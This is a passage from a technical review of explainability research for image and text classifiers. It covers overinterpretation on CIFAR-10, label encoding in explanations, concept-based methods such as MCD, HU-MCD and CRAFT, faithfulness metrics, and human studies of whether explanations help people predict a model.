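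Carter and colleagues instead think that CIFAR-10 contains many separate patterns that are each enough to identify a class, and that different networks learn different ones. To check that the patterns are real, they trained new networks on the remnants alone, which rules out unfamiliarity as an explanation. The new networks labelled the remnants of unseen photographs with 92% to 95% accuracy, almost as well as networks that train and test on full images. On ImageNet, a new Inception v3 reached 71.4% using 10% of the pixels, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole photographs. They conclude that the remnants contain valid statistical signals from the datasets.

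A trained network chose these pixels after processing the whole photograph, so their positions can reveal the label. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same risk with words selected from film reviews, and ROAR has it too.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, call this encoding. Let $e(x)$ be the set of pixels a method selects from image $x$, and let $x_v=a$ mean that the pixels at positions $v$ have the values $a$. The method encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that it makes,

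$$P\big(y\mid x_v=a,\ e(x)=v\big)\neq P\big(y\mid x_v=a\big)$$

In words, knowing that the method chose these pixels says something about the label that the pixels themselves do not.

Encoding can arise without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examined a method that trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the label from them. The method identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy using a single pixel per picture. The remnants leave far more room for a code, because choosing 51 pixels out of 1,024 can convey almost 290 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes fewer than four.

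Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the shape of a mask can reveal. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks that recorded only which positions were hidden, not pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. These masks came from gradient-based attribution methods, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the remnants, but it shows that a mask's shape alone can reveal a great deal about an image's class.

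There is more direct evidence in Carter and colleagues' own results. They trained each type of network on remnants chosen by each of the others:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on full images | ResNet20 trained on the remnants | ResNet18 trained on the remnants | VGG16 trained on the remnants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
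| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

The accuracy depends mostly on which network chose the pixels, and hardly at all on which one was trained on them. ResNet20, by far the smallest of the three networks, is more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose (94.9%) than with whole photographs (92.5%). Hiding most of a photograph can't add information about what is in it. The most likely explanation is that ResNet18's choice of pixels encodes its prediction, and ResNet20 learns to decode it.

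To limit leaks, Carter and colleagues always chose pixels that supported the network's predicted label rather than the true label. This keeps the true label from leaking when the network misclassifies a picture, but the prediction can still leak, and it is right about 95% of the time.

Their results with random pixels support their reply better, because a random choice can't reveal anything about the label. Networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image reached 50% to 54% accuracy, when guessing would give 10%. On ImageNet, a random 10% gave 64.5%, not far below the 71.4% for chosen pixels. So a sparse scattering of pixels does contain a lot of information about the class. It's less clear that people can't see it, at least on ImageNet, where 10% of a photograph is nearly 9,000 pixels, about as many as in a 95 by 95 thumbnail.

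A better test would be to train a network on randomly masked images and then have it label the chosen remnants. Random masks can't teach the network to read a label from the choice of what to keep, so its accuracy should fall sharply if that choice was carrying the label. EVAL-X, an evaluation method by Jethani and colleagues, works this way. Carter and colleagues trained suitable networks but tested them only on random remnants and full images. Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes the label in the choice, but that when explanations have to be small, one that does can outscore one that doesn't. They proposed a stricter score, STRIPE-X, that always ranks the encoding explanation lower.

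Even a clean result would not show how the original network processes a whole photograph. The ResNet20 and ResNet18 networks trained on remnants classified only about 21% of full images correctly. Carter and colleagues attribute this to full images being unfamiliar to these networks, and acknowledge that a network trained on remnants may not use the same features as one trained on complete pictures. Their reply shows that small sets of pixels can carry real information about the class, though the 92% to 95% accuracy probably overstates how much. The reply does not show that the original networks relied on those pixels.

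### The same effect in text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found something similar in language models. They defined the importance of a word $x_i$ as the confidence lost when it is removed:

$$g(x_i)=f(y\mid x)-f(y\mid x_{-i})$$

Input reduction uses the gradient to estimate how important each word is, removes the least important one, and recalculates, repeating these steps for as long as the prediction stays the same. It follows several promising orders of removal at once to get the shortest possible result.

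In one example, a model reads a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and answers the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The model still had the full paragraph, but a person given only "did" as the question would not know what to look for.

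Feng and colleagues tested people on 200 examples from each of three tasks. When crowd workers saw the reduced questions instead of the originals, their score on questions about a paragraph fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on questions about a picture fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The models gave the same answers to both versions. Feng and colleagues also made the comparison that is missing from the CIFAR-10 study, by showing people a reduced question next to an equally short one made by deleting words at random and asking which they preferred. For the paragraph questions, people chose the reduced version 53.7% of the time, so they barely distinguished it from the randomly shortened one.

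Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. A model isn't trained to be unsure about nonsense, so its confidence doesn't necessarily fall when a question stops making sense. In one example, the paragraph was about where two American football teams practised, and the first word removed from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was "Broncos". Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Crothers and colleagues later found that masking more words moves a text's internal representation further from those of the training data, which also suggests that strange inputs are part of the explanation.

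Some of the words left in Feng and colleagues' reduced examples, however, may be real clues in the dataset, even though they mean little to a reader. Feng and colleagues took 150 reduced examples from a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave them to a model with a different design. It made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, so these examples transfer far better than the CIFAR-10 specks. Other researchers had already shown that a model can learn to do this task without seeing the first sentence, because the wording of the second often gives the answer away.

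A mask that looks like noise can thus describe a model accurately, whether the specks or leftover words are real regularities in the data that people can't see or work only because of how the model behaves on strange inputs. But the mask shows only that these pixels are enough for the label. The same picture can contain several separate subsets that are each enough, so the mask doesn't show which of them the model used.

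### Making the subsets larger

Carter and colleagues tested two ways to reduce overinterpretation, both of which change the model rather than the explanation method. One is ensembling, which averages the outputs of several networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18 networks was 96.1% accurate, compared with 95.2% for a single network, and its sufficient subsets were larger. Carter and colleagues suggest that the subsets were larger because each network responds to different specks, so the ensemble becomes confident only when enough of them are present together.

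Input dropout hides a random 20% of the pixels in every image, during both training and use. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on images with added noise, blur and other damage. It also made the subsets larger. Adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to tiny deliberate changes in an image, did not prevent overinterpretation in the one network tested.

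Larger subsets are weak evidence that either remedy makes explanations more meaningful. Carter and colleagues used size as a measure because people's accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels, but that only shows that people do better when they see more of the same photograph. Even with 30% of the pixels showing, the volunteers were wrong more than half the time. They were never asked to label subsets from an ensemble or a network with input dropout.

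Feng and colleagues did test their remedy on people. They continued training their models with an extra term that rewards uncertainty on reduced inputs $\tilde x$:

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(f(y\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's predictions, which is highest when it rates every answer equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Training with this term barely changed accuracy on normal inputs. The average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's score on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a reader can make sense of. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect.

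This suggests that the models never needed remnants like "did" to do well on normal questions, which supports the strange-input reading, at least for text. On the sentence task, however, people improved by about five points or less when the second sentence followed from or contradicted the first, and did slightly worse when it did neither.

### Newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the CIFAR-10 study or repeated its human test on current models. Carter and colleagues applied their search to one vision transformer, a more recent type of network, and the examples they show look much like the others.

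The closest follow-up is *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, which compared 15 ImageNet models of five types on 1,000 photographs. Its algorithm, ReX, divides a picture into blocks, hides different combinations of them, and subdivides the blocks that keep the label. After repeating this from different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels and restores them in order until the original label returns. ReX has no confidence threshold, so the model's confidence in the label may be quite low at that point.

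The largest models needed the fewest pixels. EVA Giant, which has about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, while Inception v3 needed 23.9%. Different types of model also needed different pixels. The overlap between the pixel sets for the best models of each type was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical sets. This fits the earlier finding that subsets rarely transfer between networks.

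Two other results disagree with Carter and colleagues. The sets were slightly larger for misclassified images, by about 2.6% of the picture, whereas theirs were smaller. The different datasets and stopping rules might explain this, but a person can't use the number of pixels to judge whether to trust a label without first checking whether larger sets go with correct or incorrect labels for that model and method. Earlier studies that compared ReX's sets with outlines drawn by people also found that the sets almost always lie on or overlap the object, which is another reason to doubt that the border pixels reveal what ImageNet models generally rely on.

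Smaller sets aren't clearly a bad sign, either. The follow-up suggests that they may indicate overfitting, but also that models with large sets perform worse on blanked-out images. EVA Giant classified 89% of the labelled photographs correctly and Inception v3 80%, so measuring overinterpretation by set size would make the more accurate model look worse.

Some very small masks are readable, so small size alone doesn't make a mask look like noise. *EXP-CAM* (2025) shows a photograph of an otter reduced to about 2% of its pixels, mostly the face and fur texture, and the classifier still gives it the same label with high confidence. That is a smaller share of the picture than the average CIFAR-10 subset covers. In another example, a classifier mistakes a wooden toilet seat for a paintbrush, and the mask shows that it was responding to the decorative print on the seat. These are selected examples,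 and no one tested viewers on them.

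## Are explanations built from concepts easier to understand?

Concept-based explanations replace scattered pixels with larger units, such as a wheel or a patch of striped fur, and usually show several examples of each unit from different photographs. People recognise many of these units, but the number depends on how a method cuts them out, and it can differ widely between two methods with similar faithfulness scores.

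### How methods find concepts

Early concept methods needed people to supply example images of every concept they wanted to test. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE, which finds the concepts itself:

1. Take about 50 images of one class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, run the network on it, and record the activations (internal values) in a late layer.
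3. Group segments with similar activations and discard the outliers. Each remaining group is a concept.
4. Score each concept by the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards those of the concept. This is the TCAV score, which ACE takes from an earlier method.

The concepts ACE identified as most important for classifying police vans included the tyres and the police logo. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to pick the odd one out from sets of six image segments. Participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% of participants on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

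ACE stretches segments out of proportion and fills the space around them with a plain colour, so the network again receives unusual inputs. Later methods often use non-negative matrix factorisation instead. They put the activations from many images into a table $A$, with one row per image or patch, and look for two smaller tables without negative entries such that

$$A\approx UW^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, a direction in the network's internal representation, and $U$ records how much of each concept every row contains. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) describe two well-known examples in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. ICE factorises the network's activation grids, while CRAFT factorises the activations of square crops, which need resizing but no filling.

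Another method, Explain Any Concept, uses a separate network, the Segment Anything Model, to outline objects and their parts in a single photograph. The method treats these regions as concepts and does not look for the same pattern in other images. Its output is therefore closer to a mask with neat edges than to a concept that recurs across images.

### Adding and removing concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues also adapted insertion and deletion to concepts. Concept insertion starts with an empty image and restores one concept at a time, most important first, while tracking how far the prediction recovers. Concept deletion removes them in the same order. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the top five concepts restored about 80% of the network's original accuracy. Removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had got right.

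The names for these tests vary. Ghorbani and colleagues called them "smallest sufficient concepts" and "smallest destroying concepts". "Concept accumulation" is a reasonable description of the insertion test, but it isn't a standard name. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues use the related word "cumulatively" for the opposite procedure, in which each removed concept stays hidden while the next one is removed.

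Another experiment in the ACE paper shows that the arrangement of concepts can have little effect on a network's classifications. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network correctly labelled more than 80% of these collages for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to label an image "basketball", and they were a more important concept for that class than the ball. Of 50 training images the researchers inspected, 48 contained a jersey. Viewers can make sense of this explanation, unlike the dog specks, because they can recognise each piece, even though the collage as a whole doesn't show a basketball game.

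Concept deletion has its own flaw. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that accuracy drops most steeply when the complete object is treated as one concept. Such an explanation would be easy to recognise but no more informative than an ordinary attribution map. In their tests, two methods that force concepts to be at right angles to each other behaved much like this, with accuracy levelling off after the first concept was deleted. Vielhaben and colleagues counted this against the methods, but the metric does not penalise it.

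### Why MCD's contributions add up

MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues' method, can account exactly for a network's output. It works on the last layer before the classification step, where a network such as ResNet50 represents a photograph as a coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, with a vector of 2,048 numbers in each cell. MCD collects these vectors from many photographs and clusters them so that each cluster lies close to a flat subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane in many dimensions. The main directions of each cluster together define one concept.

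Earlier methods had represented a concept as a single direction. MCD's concepts can have dozens, which lets a few of them cover much more of what the network uses. Directions that no concept covers go into a remainder, so any vector $\phi$ splits in exactly one way:

$$\phi=\phi^1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^n+\phi^{\text{rest}}$$

To score a class, the network averages the vectors over the grid, multiplies the result by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. The result is the logit, the raw score before the network converts it to a probability. Because these operations are linear, the logit splits in the same way:

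$$\text{logit}-b=\phi\cdot w=\phi^1\cdot w+\dots+\phi^n\cdot w+\phi^{\text{rest}}\cdot w$$

Each term is the contribution of one concept. Suppose the averaged vector is $(2,1,3)$ and the weights are $(1,2,1)$, so the logit without the constant is $2+2+3=7$. If one concept covers the first two numbers and the remainder covers the third, the concept contributes 4 and the remainder 3. This split is exact and doesn't require retraining the network.

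Badly chosen concepts would give an equally exact total. If the concept covered the first and third numbers instead, the contributions would be 5 and 2, which also add up to 7. Random directions would give an exact total too, because the remainder includes whatever they miss. An exact total shows that the arithmetic matches the network's, but not that the network uses the concept as a unit or that a person could recognise it.

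Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measure how much the named concepts cover. Their completeness score compares the part of the weights that falls in the remainder with the whole:

$$\eta=1-\frac{|w^{\text{rest}}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

In the example with the first two numbers, $\eta=1-1/6\approx 0.83$. For ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts, each with about 44 dimensions, to reach a score of 0.5. A version limited to one dimension per concept needed 147 concepts. In a 2,048-dimensional space, random dimensions equal in number to the total across MCD's concepts would score only about 0.1, so MCD's concepts capture directions that matter to the classifier.

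It is less clear how a viewer should interpret a 44-dimensional concept. MCD shows the photographs in which the concept is most active, and the viewer has to infer what they have in common. For a police van, Vielhaben and colleagues interpreted the concepts as windows and livery; livery; blue lights; a building; and tyres. They relied on their own reading of the pictures to judge clarity and did not test other people. They also warned that MCD might confuse non-experts, because networks probably don't rely entirely on human-like features. They still chose not to push the method towards readable concepts, since this could make a network seem more interpretable than it is.

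### From grid cells to segments

Like Grad-CAM maps, MCD's maps have one value per grid cell and are stretched to fit the photograph. On a typical 224 by 224 image, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. One square may contain part of an ear, some fur and some background, and the edge of a highlighted region follows the grid instead of the ear. Grobrügge and colleagues describe these regions as ambiguous and block-like. The exact sum doesn't make it clearer what a region contains, because it only accounts for how much the region contributed.

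*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* proposes HU-MCD, which keeps MCD's arithmetic but replaces the grid cells with image segments. The Segment Anything Model divides 400 photographs per class into segments, which HU-MCD clusters by the network's activations. It bases the number of clusters on the average number of segments per image. The paper's supplement lists between 11 and 20 clusters per class, with completeness scores from 0.65 to 0.79.

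HU-MCD uses layer masking, which other researchers developed, to run the network on a segment without filling the space around it. The mask passes through the network with the image, and each layer discards values that come only from hidden pixels. Near the edges, layer masking fills in the average of neighbouring visible pixels, but this would blur a closely cut tyre into a uniform patch. HU-MCD therefore starts masking after the first layer, which lets in a thin strip of the surroundings. It also shrinks large masks so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

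Grobrügge and colleagues recruited 41 people online to compare ACE, MCD and HU-MCD. Each question showed a photograph with one concept highlighted and five groups of example images, all from the same class. Participants had to choose the group the highlighted region belonged to, and could select up to three groups or none. They also marked which groups they recognised and described those in one or two words. Everyone answered five questions per method, drawn from a pool of 300.

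| | ACE | MCD | HU-MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 42.9% | 31.2% | 70.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 45.7% | 50.3% | 67.1% |
| Recognisable and given a unique description | 37.8% | 38.4% | 61.0% |

MCD's accuracy was not far above the roughly 20% expected from guessing, although participants said they recognised half of its concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class looked very similar, so a person could recognise each one as part of a dog but struggle to tell them apart. This probably also explains why ACE did so much worse here than in its original test. Picking out one image that doesn't belong is easier than choosing between five concepts from the same class.

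The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues made it produce at least five concepts per class to give participants enough answers to choose from, but in the original experiments it had needed slightly fewer than five on average. Forcing it to find more may have split some concepts into near-duplicates, though the 39-point gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it. The study also measured only understandability. Participants sorted pieces of pictures into groups and did not have to predict what the network would do.

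HU-MCD scored better on faithfulness than MCD and ACE in concept deletion, averaged over 500 photographs. In concept insertion, it did about as well as MCD or better, while ACE did little better than chance. Some of HU-MCD's advantage probably comes from how it hides pixels, since results in the supplement are worse when a grey fill replaces layer masking.

MCD did much better than ACE at restoring the network's prediction, but people matched significantly fewer of its concepts correctly. A researcher who chose between the two based only on concept insertion would have picked the one that people found harder to use.

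### What newer methods tested on people

Elisha and colleagues found the same reversal with their method, ConEx. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model searches photographs for them. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object. For each one, it averages the activations of segments that show it and subtracts the average for segments that show other attributes. The difference is a direction that ConEx can test for in new images.

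Elisha and colleagues gave 58 people the same matching task as in the HU-MCD study and also ran concept insertion and deletion on ResNet50:

| | Concept insertion (higher is better) | Concept deletion (lower is better) | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 44.9 | 10.8 | 58.5% |
| MCD | 48.2 | 9.6 | 34.3% |
| ConEx | 51.2 | 8.7 | 72.1% |

MCD again beat ACE on both metrics but did clearly worse than ACE with people. ConEx did best on both metrics and with people, so concepts can be readable without scoring lower on these metrics. HU-MCD was not in the comparison, and its 70.2% comes from different participants and images, so the two studies can't show whether ConEx or HU-MCD is clearer.

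The significance tests in the ConEx study are puzzling, however. For correct matches, the p-value for ACE against MCD was 0.028, compared with 0.029 in the HU-MCD study, even though the ConEx study had a gap twice as large and a bigger sample. Until someone explains this, the HU-MCD study is the safer evidence. ConEx also starts from a list of named attributes, so it would miss any pattern that a network may rely on but that has no name.

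Bianchi and colleagues compared CRAFT with their own method, Activation-Based Concepts. CRAFT crops squares at random, while Activation-Based Concepts crops rectangles around areas where the network is active. Their method then applies matrix factorisation, discards concepts whose examples are too dissimilar and merges concepts that are nearly the same.

Players in a matching game answered 40 questions, half using Activation-Based Concepts and half using CRAFT. For each question, they saw one example image and chose which of three groups of five images it matched. They could earn half a point by choosing two groups if one was correct. Among the 216 people in the analysis, the average score was 94.9% for Activation-Based Concepts and 69.3% for CRAFT. Machine-learning experts did no better than others. Merging similar concepts makes the game easier because the wrong answers look less like the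 right one, and CRAFT's default of ten concepts per class often produced overlapping concepts. The comparison is still fair, because merging similar concepts also helps people who read the explanations.

The two methods produced similar curves in the concept deletion test on 5,000 photographs. The main difference was that removing the top concept from Activation-Based Concepts caused a larger initial drop. The methods therefore differed only slightly in measured faithfulness, even though they differed by about 26 points in how well people could use the explanations.

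Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, changed the factorisation itself. They objected that ICE and CRAFT rebuild a network's activations without checking whether the rebuilt version gives the same prediction. For photographs of trains that a network had classified perfectly, its accuracy fell to 40% when it received CRAFT's reconstruction. FACE adds a penalty for changing the prediction:

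$$\min_{U,W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|A-UW^{\top}\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{\top})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the classification step, KL measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With ResNet-34 on ImageNet, FACE scored 0.969 on concept insertion and 0.891 on concept deletion, compared with 0.932 and 0.752 for CRAFT. The deletion scores measure the area above the curve, so higher is better. Because of this, and because the test removes concepts from the internal representation instead of the photograph, the scores are not comparable with those for ConEx. FACE also has an advantage on this test because the test is close to what FACE optimises.

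FACE's concepts can be less intuitive than CRAFT's. For a rabbit, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For a classifier of grey-haired people, CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. FACE's concepts may describe the networks more accurately, but Bhusal and colleagues did not test FACE on people, and they acknowledge that the penalty's effect on readability is unknown.

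*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) builds the concepts into the network, so its explanations are not post-hoc. The network's output is exactly a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that depend on the image. Inside the network, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of thousands, and later layers receive only this rewritten version. The concept contributions therefore add up to the logit, whereas MCD leaves an unexplained remainder. This design lowers ImageNet accuracy by less than three points. Removing concepts in order of their contributions reduced the logit faster than removing them in order of the importance scores that ACE and CRAFT use.

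In the FaCT study, 38 volunteers rated concepts from 1 to 5 for interpretability. FaCT's concepts scored much higher than individual channels of the original network, but the study did not compare them with concepts from another method. Ratings are also weaker evidence than matching tasks, as the HU-MCD study shows, because people may say they recognise a concept that they can't distinguish from similar ones. Early-layer concepts that people had rated poorly from images alone scored about half a point higher when a second group also saw a map of where each concept appeared. Part of that rise may be chance, since concepts selected for their low scores would tend to score higher with a second group even without the maps.

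### Readable concepts that misdescribe the network

Concept explanations can also be clear but inaccurate. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that common tests make these explanations look more faithful than they are. They object to concept deletion for the familiar reason that it creates unusual inputs, and also because nobody knows how to remove one concept without disturbing others.

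Other tests try to reproduce the network's output from the explanation instead of using deletion. ICE's test converts the concepts back into activations and runs the rest of the original network. ConceptSHAP, another concept method, trains a small additional network to do the conversion. Kumar and Ahuja object that a viewer sees a few concepts with importance scores and can't carry out such calculations. Both tests also leave out the importance scores, so an explanation could rank its concepts wrongly and still get a perfect score.

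Their alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only what the explanation gives the viewer. Let $c_{i,k}$ be how strongly concept $k$ of class $i$ is present in an image, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ its importance. The reconstructed score for the class is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,c_{i,k}$$

SURF converts the scores for all classes into probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compares them with the network's own probabilities $p_i$:

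$$\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

The result is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If the network gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3 even though both rank "dog" first. A second metric averages the errors in the raw scores. SURF never alters the image or the activations, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs doesn't apply to it.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations of known quality, starting with a perfect one made of the network's own final weights. SURF's error was 0 for this explanation, 0.86 when they randomised the importance scores, and 0.88 when they randomised the concepts as well. ICE's test still reported a perfect result with random importance scores. ConceptSHAP's test reproduced the network's label 9% of the time from the perfect explanation and 98% of the time from the fully random one. SURF's error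 of 0 was guaranteed because SURF has the same form as a network's final layer, but the other tests' failures on random explanations are serious.

They then evaluated seven methods with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object:

| Method | Same label as the network | SURF probability error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
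| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

The other two methods, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP, had errors of about 0.9 and rarely gave the right label. HU-MCD almost always reproduced the network's label, but on average it put 38% of the probability on the wrong classes.

This is consistent with MCD's exact sum, which HU-MCD shares, because the sum is exact only when it includes the remainder, meaning everything the named concepts leave out. SURF excludes the remainder because nobody can show it to a user as a concept. Kumar and Ahuja also blame the practice of finding each class's concepts only in images of that class. The concepts for "piano" come from images of pianos, so they can give a badly wrong piano score for a photograph of a dog.

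That second source of error matters less for some questions. A person who asks why the network chose "dog" may not need an explanation that also reproduces its score for "piano", so SURF probably overstates the problem for them. It matters more to someone who wants to know why the network was 90% confident, because that number depends on every class. SURF also assumes that people combine concepts by weighting and adding them, but Kumar and Ahuja did not test this assumption on anyone. They measured only the final layer and did not judge which explanations were readable.

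Their results also qualify the claim that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. HU-MCD had the lower error when both methods used few concepts, but MCD had the lower error when they used more. Kumar and Ahuja point out that people can hold only a few items in working memory, so HU-MCD may still be the better choice for an explanation that someone has to read. An auditor who wants the most complete account possible and is willing to study dozens of concepts would do better with MCD, though its concepts are harder to tell apart.

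## Can people predict a model better from more faithful explanations?

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output on new inputs after studying examples of its decisions with explanations. This is harder than matching concepts to examples. Someone could match every HU-MCD concept to the right examples and still be unable to predict how the network would label a new photograph.

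If faithfulness metrics measure something that people can use, people should predict a model better from explanations that score higher. A large study on images found no sign of this. A later experiment on time series, which controlled exactly how accurate the explanations were, found that people predicted worse when the explanations were badly wrong. But more than half of the people who got perfect explanations still scored below 80%.

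### Why prediction is a stricter test than a rating

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a version of the prediction task in which people also see an explanation of the new input. They thought automated measures were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them, or for methods still too immature to test on people. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the input.

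In these tests, a participant's answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested explanations of a bird classifier, scores these predictions separately from identifying the bird, because a participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake. Researchers therefore often choose test images half of which the model misclassifies. A person who ignores the explanations and names every animal correctly then scores 50%.

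People tend to overrate their understanding of a model, so asking them whether they understand it can't replace testing them, though it would be easier. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) showed 40 supervised participants and 107 crowd workers predictions of whether borrowers would repay a loan, with explanations that split each prediction into contributions from facts such as the borrower's credit history. Participants were less confident that they understood the system after the researchers tested them on it. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and have also found it in people's understanding of bicycles and tides.

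In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations that people rate highly also help them predict a model's output. Students rated explanations from 1 to 7 on how well they showed why the system "thought what it did", then predicted the model's output on altered inputs. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal therefore had no evidence that higher-rated explanations were more helpful, though this does not prove that ratings are worthless.

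Prediction tests can also mislead if the explanation gives away the answer. LIME, a widely used method, approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and that sum is a prediction of the model's output. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the human participants with a learning algorithm. After 16 training examples, the algorithm predicted the model's output 94.2% of the time with LIME explanations and 82.3% without them. After 100 examples, its accuracy with LIME was 100%. A person could also score perfectly by reading the prediction off the explanation, without learning anything else about the model.

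One remedy is to show people explanations while they learn and hide them during the test. Another precaution is a comparison group that sees the same examples without explanations, since people can learn a lot about a model just from watching it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this comparison to language models that explain their own answers, and finds that the explanations improve predictions across seven subject areas. Those explanations are sentences, though, so the result is weak evidence about maps.

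### Small gains in early studies

Hase and Bansal used both precautions in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again. In all, 32 students gave 2,166 answers about film reviews and income records, across five kinds of explanation.

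Only LIME on income records clearly helped in both kinds of simulation test. It raised people's accuracy by about 11 points, from roughly 71%. On film reviews it added one point. The margins of error were around nine or ten points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, found similarly mixed results. In one of those studies, no explanation technique did better than showing people example images from each class.

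*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the first such tests of attribution maps on a realistic image classifier. In the study, 64 people with technical backgrounds predicted whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar examples with the network's results: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw maps for the examples. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps couldn't give away the answer.

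The group with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, and the group without them predicted 55.1%. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of 14.

People were worst at predicting the network's errors. Across both groups, they predicted correctly 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly detected the animal, 46.9% for false alarms and 36.7% for misses. They expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%. The map group's own figures seem to have been 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, which would mean that nearly all of the maps' benefit came on the errors. That benefit would be encouraging because anticipating errors is one of the main reasons to explain a model, but even with maps people predicted errors no better than chance. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they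 did not design the study to compare types of outcome.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network responded to. In the map group, 83.9% of these were things a map could highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. So participants could read the maps and drew information from them, but this only slightly improved their predictions. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that maps may even distract people from properties that maps cannot highlight, such as contrast or lighting.

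They tested only one attribution method, so their results can't show whether a more faithful map would have helped more.

### Six methods and three tasks

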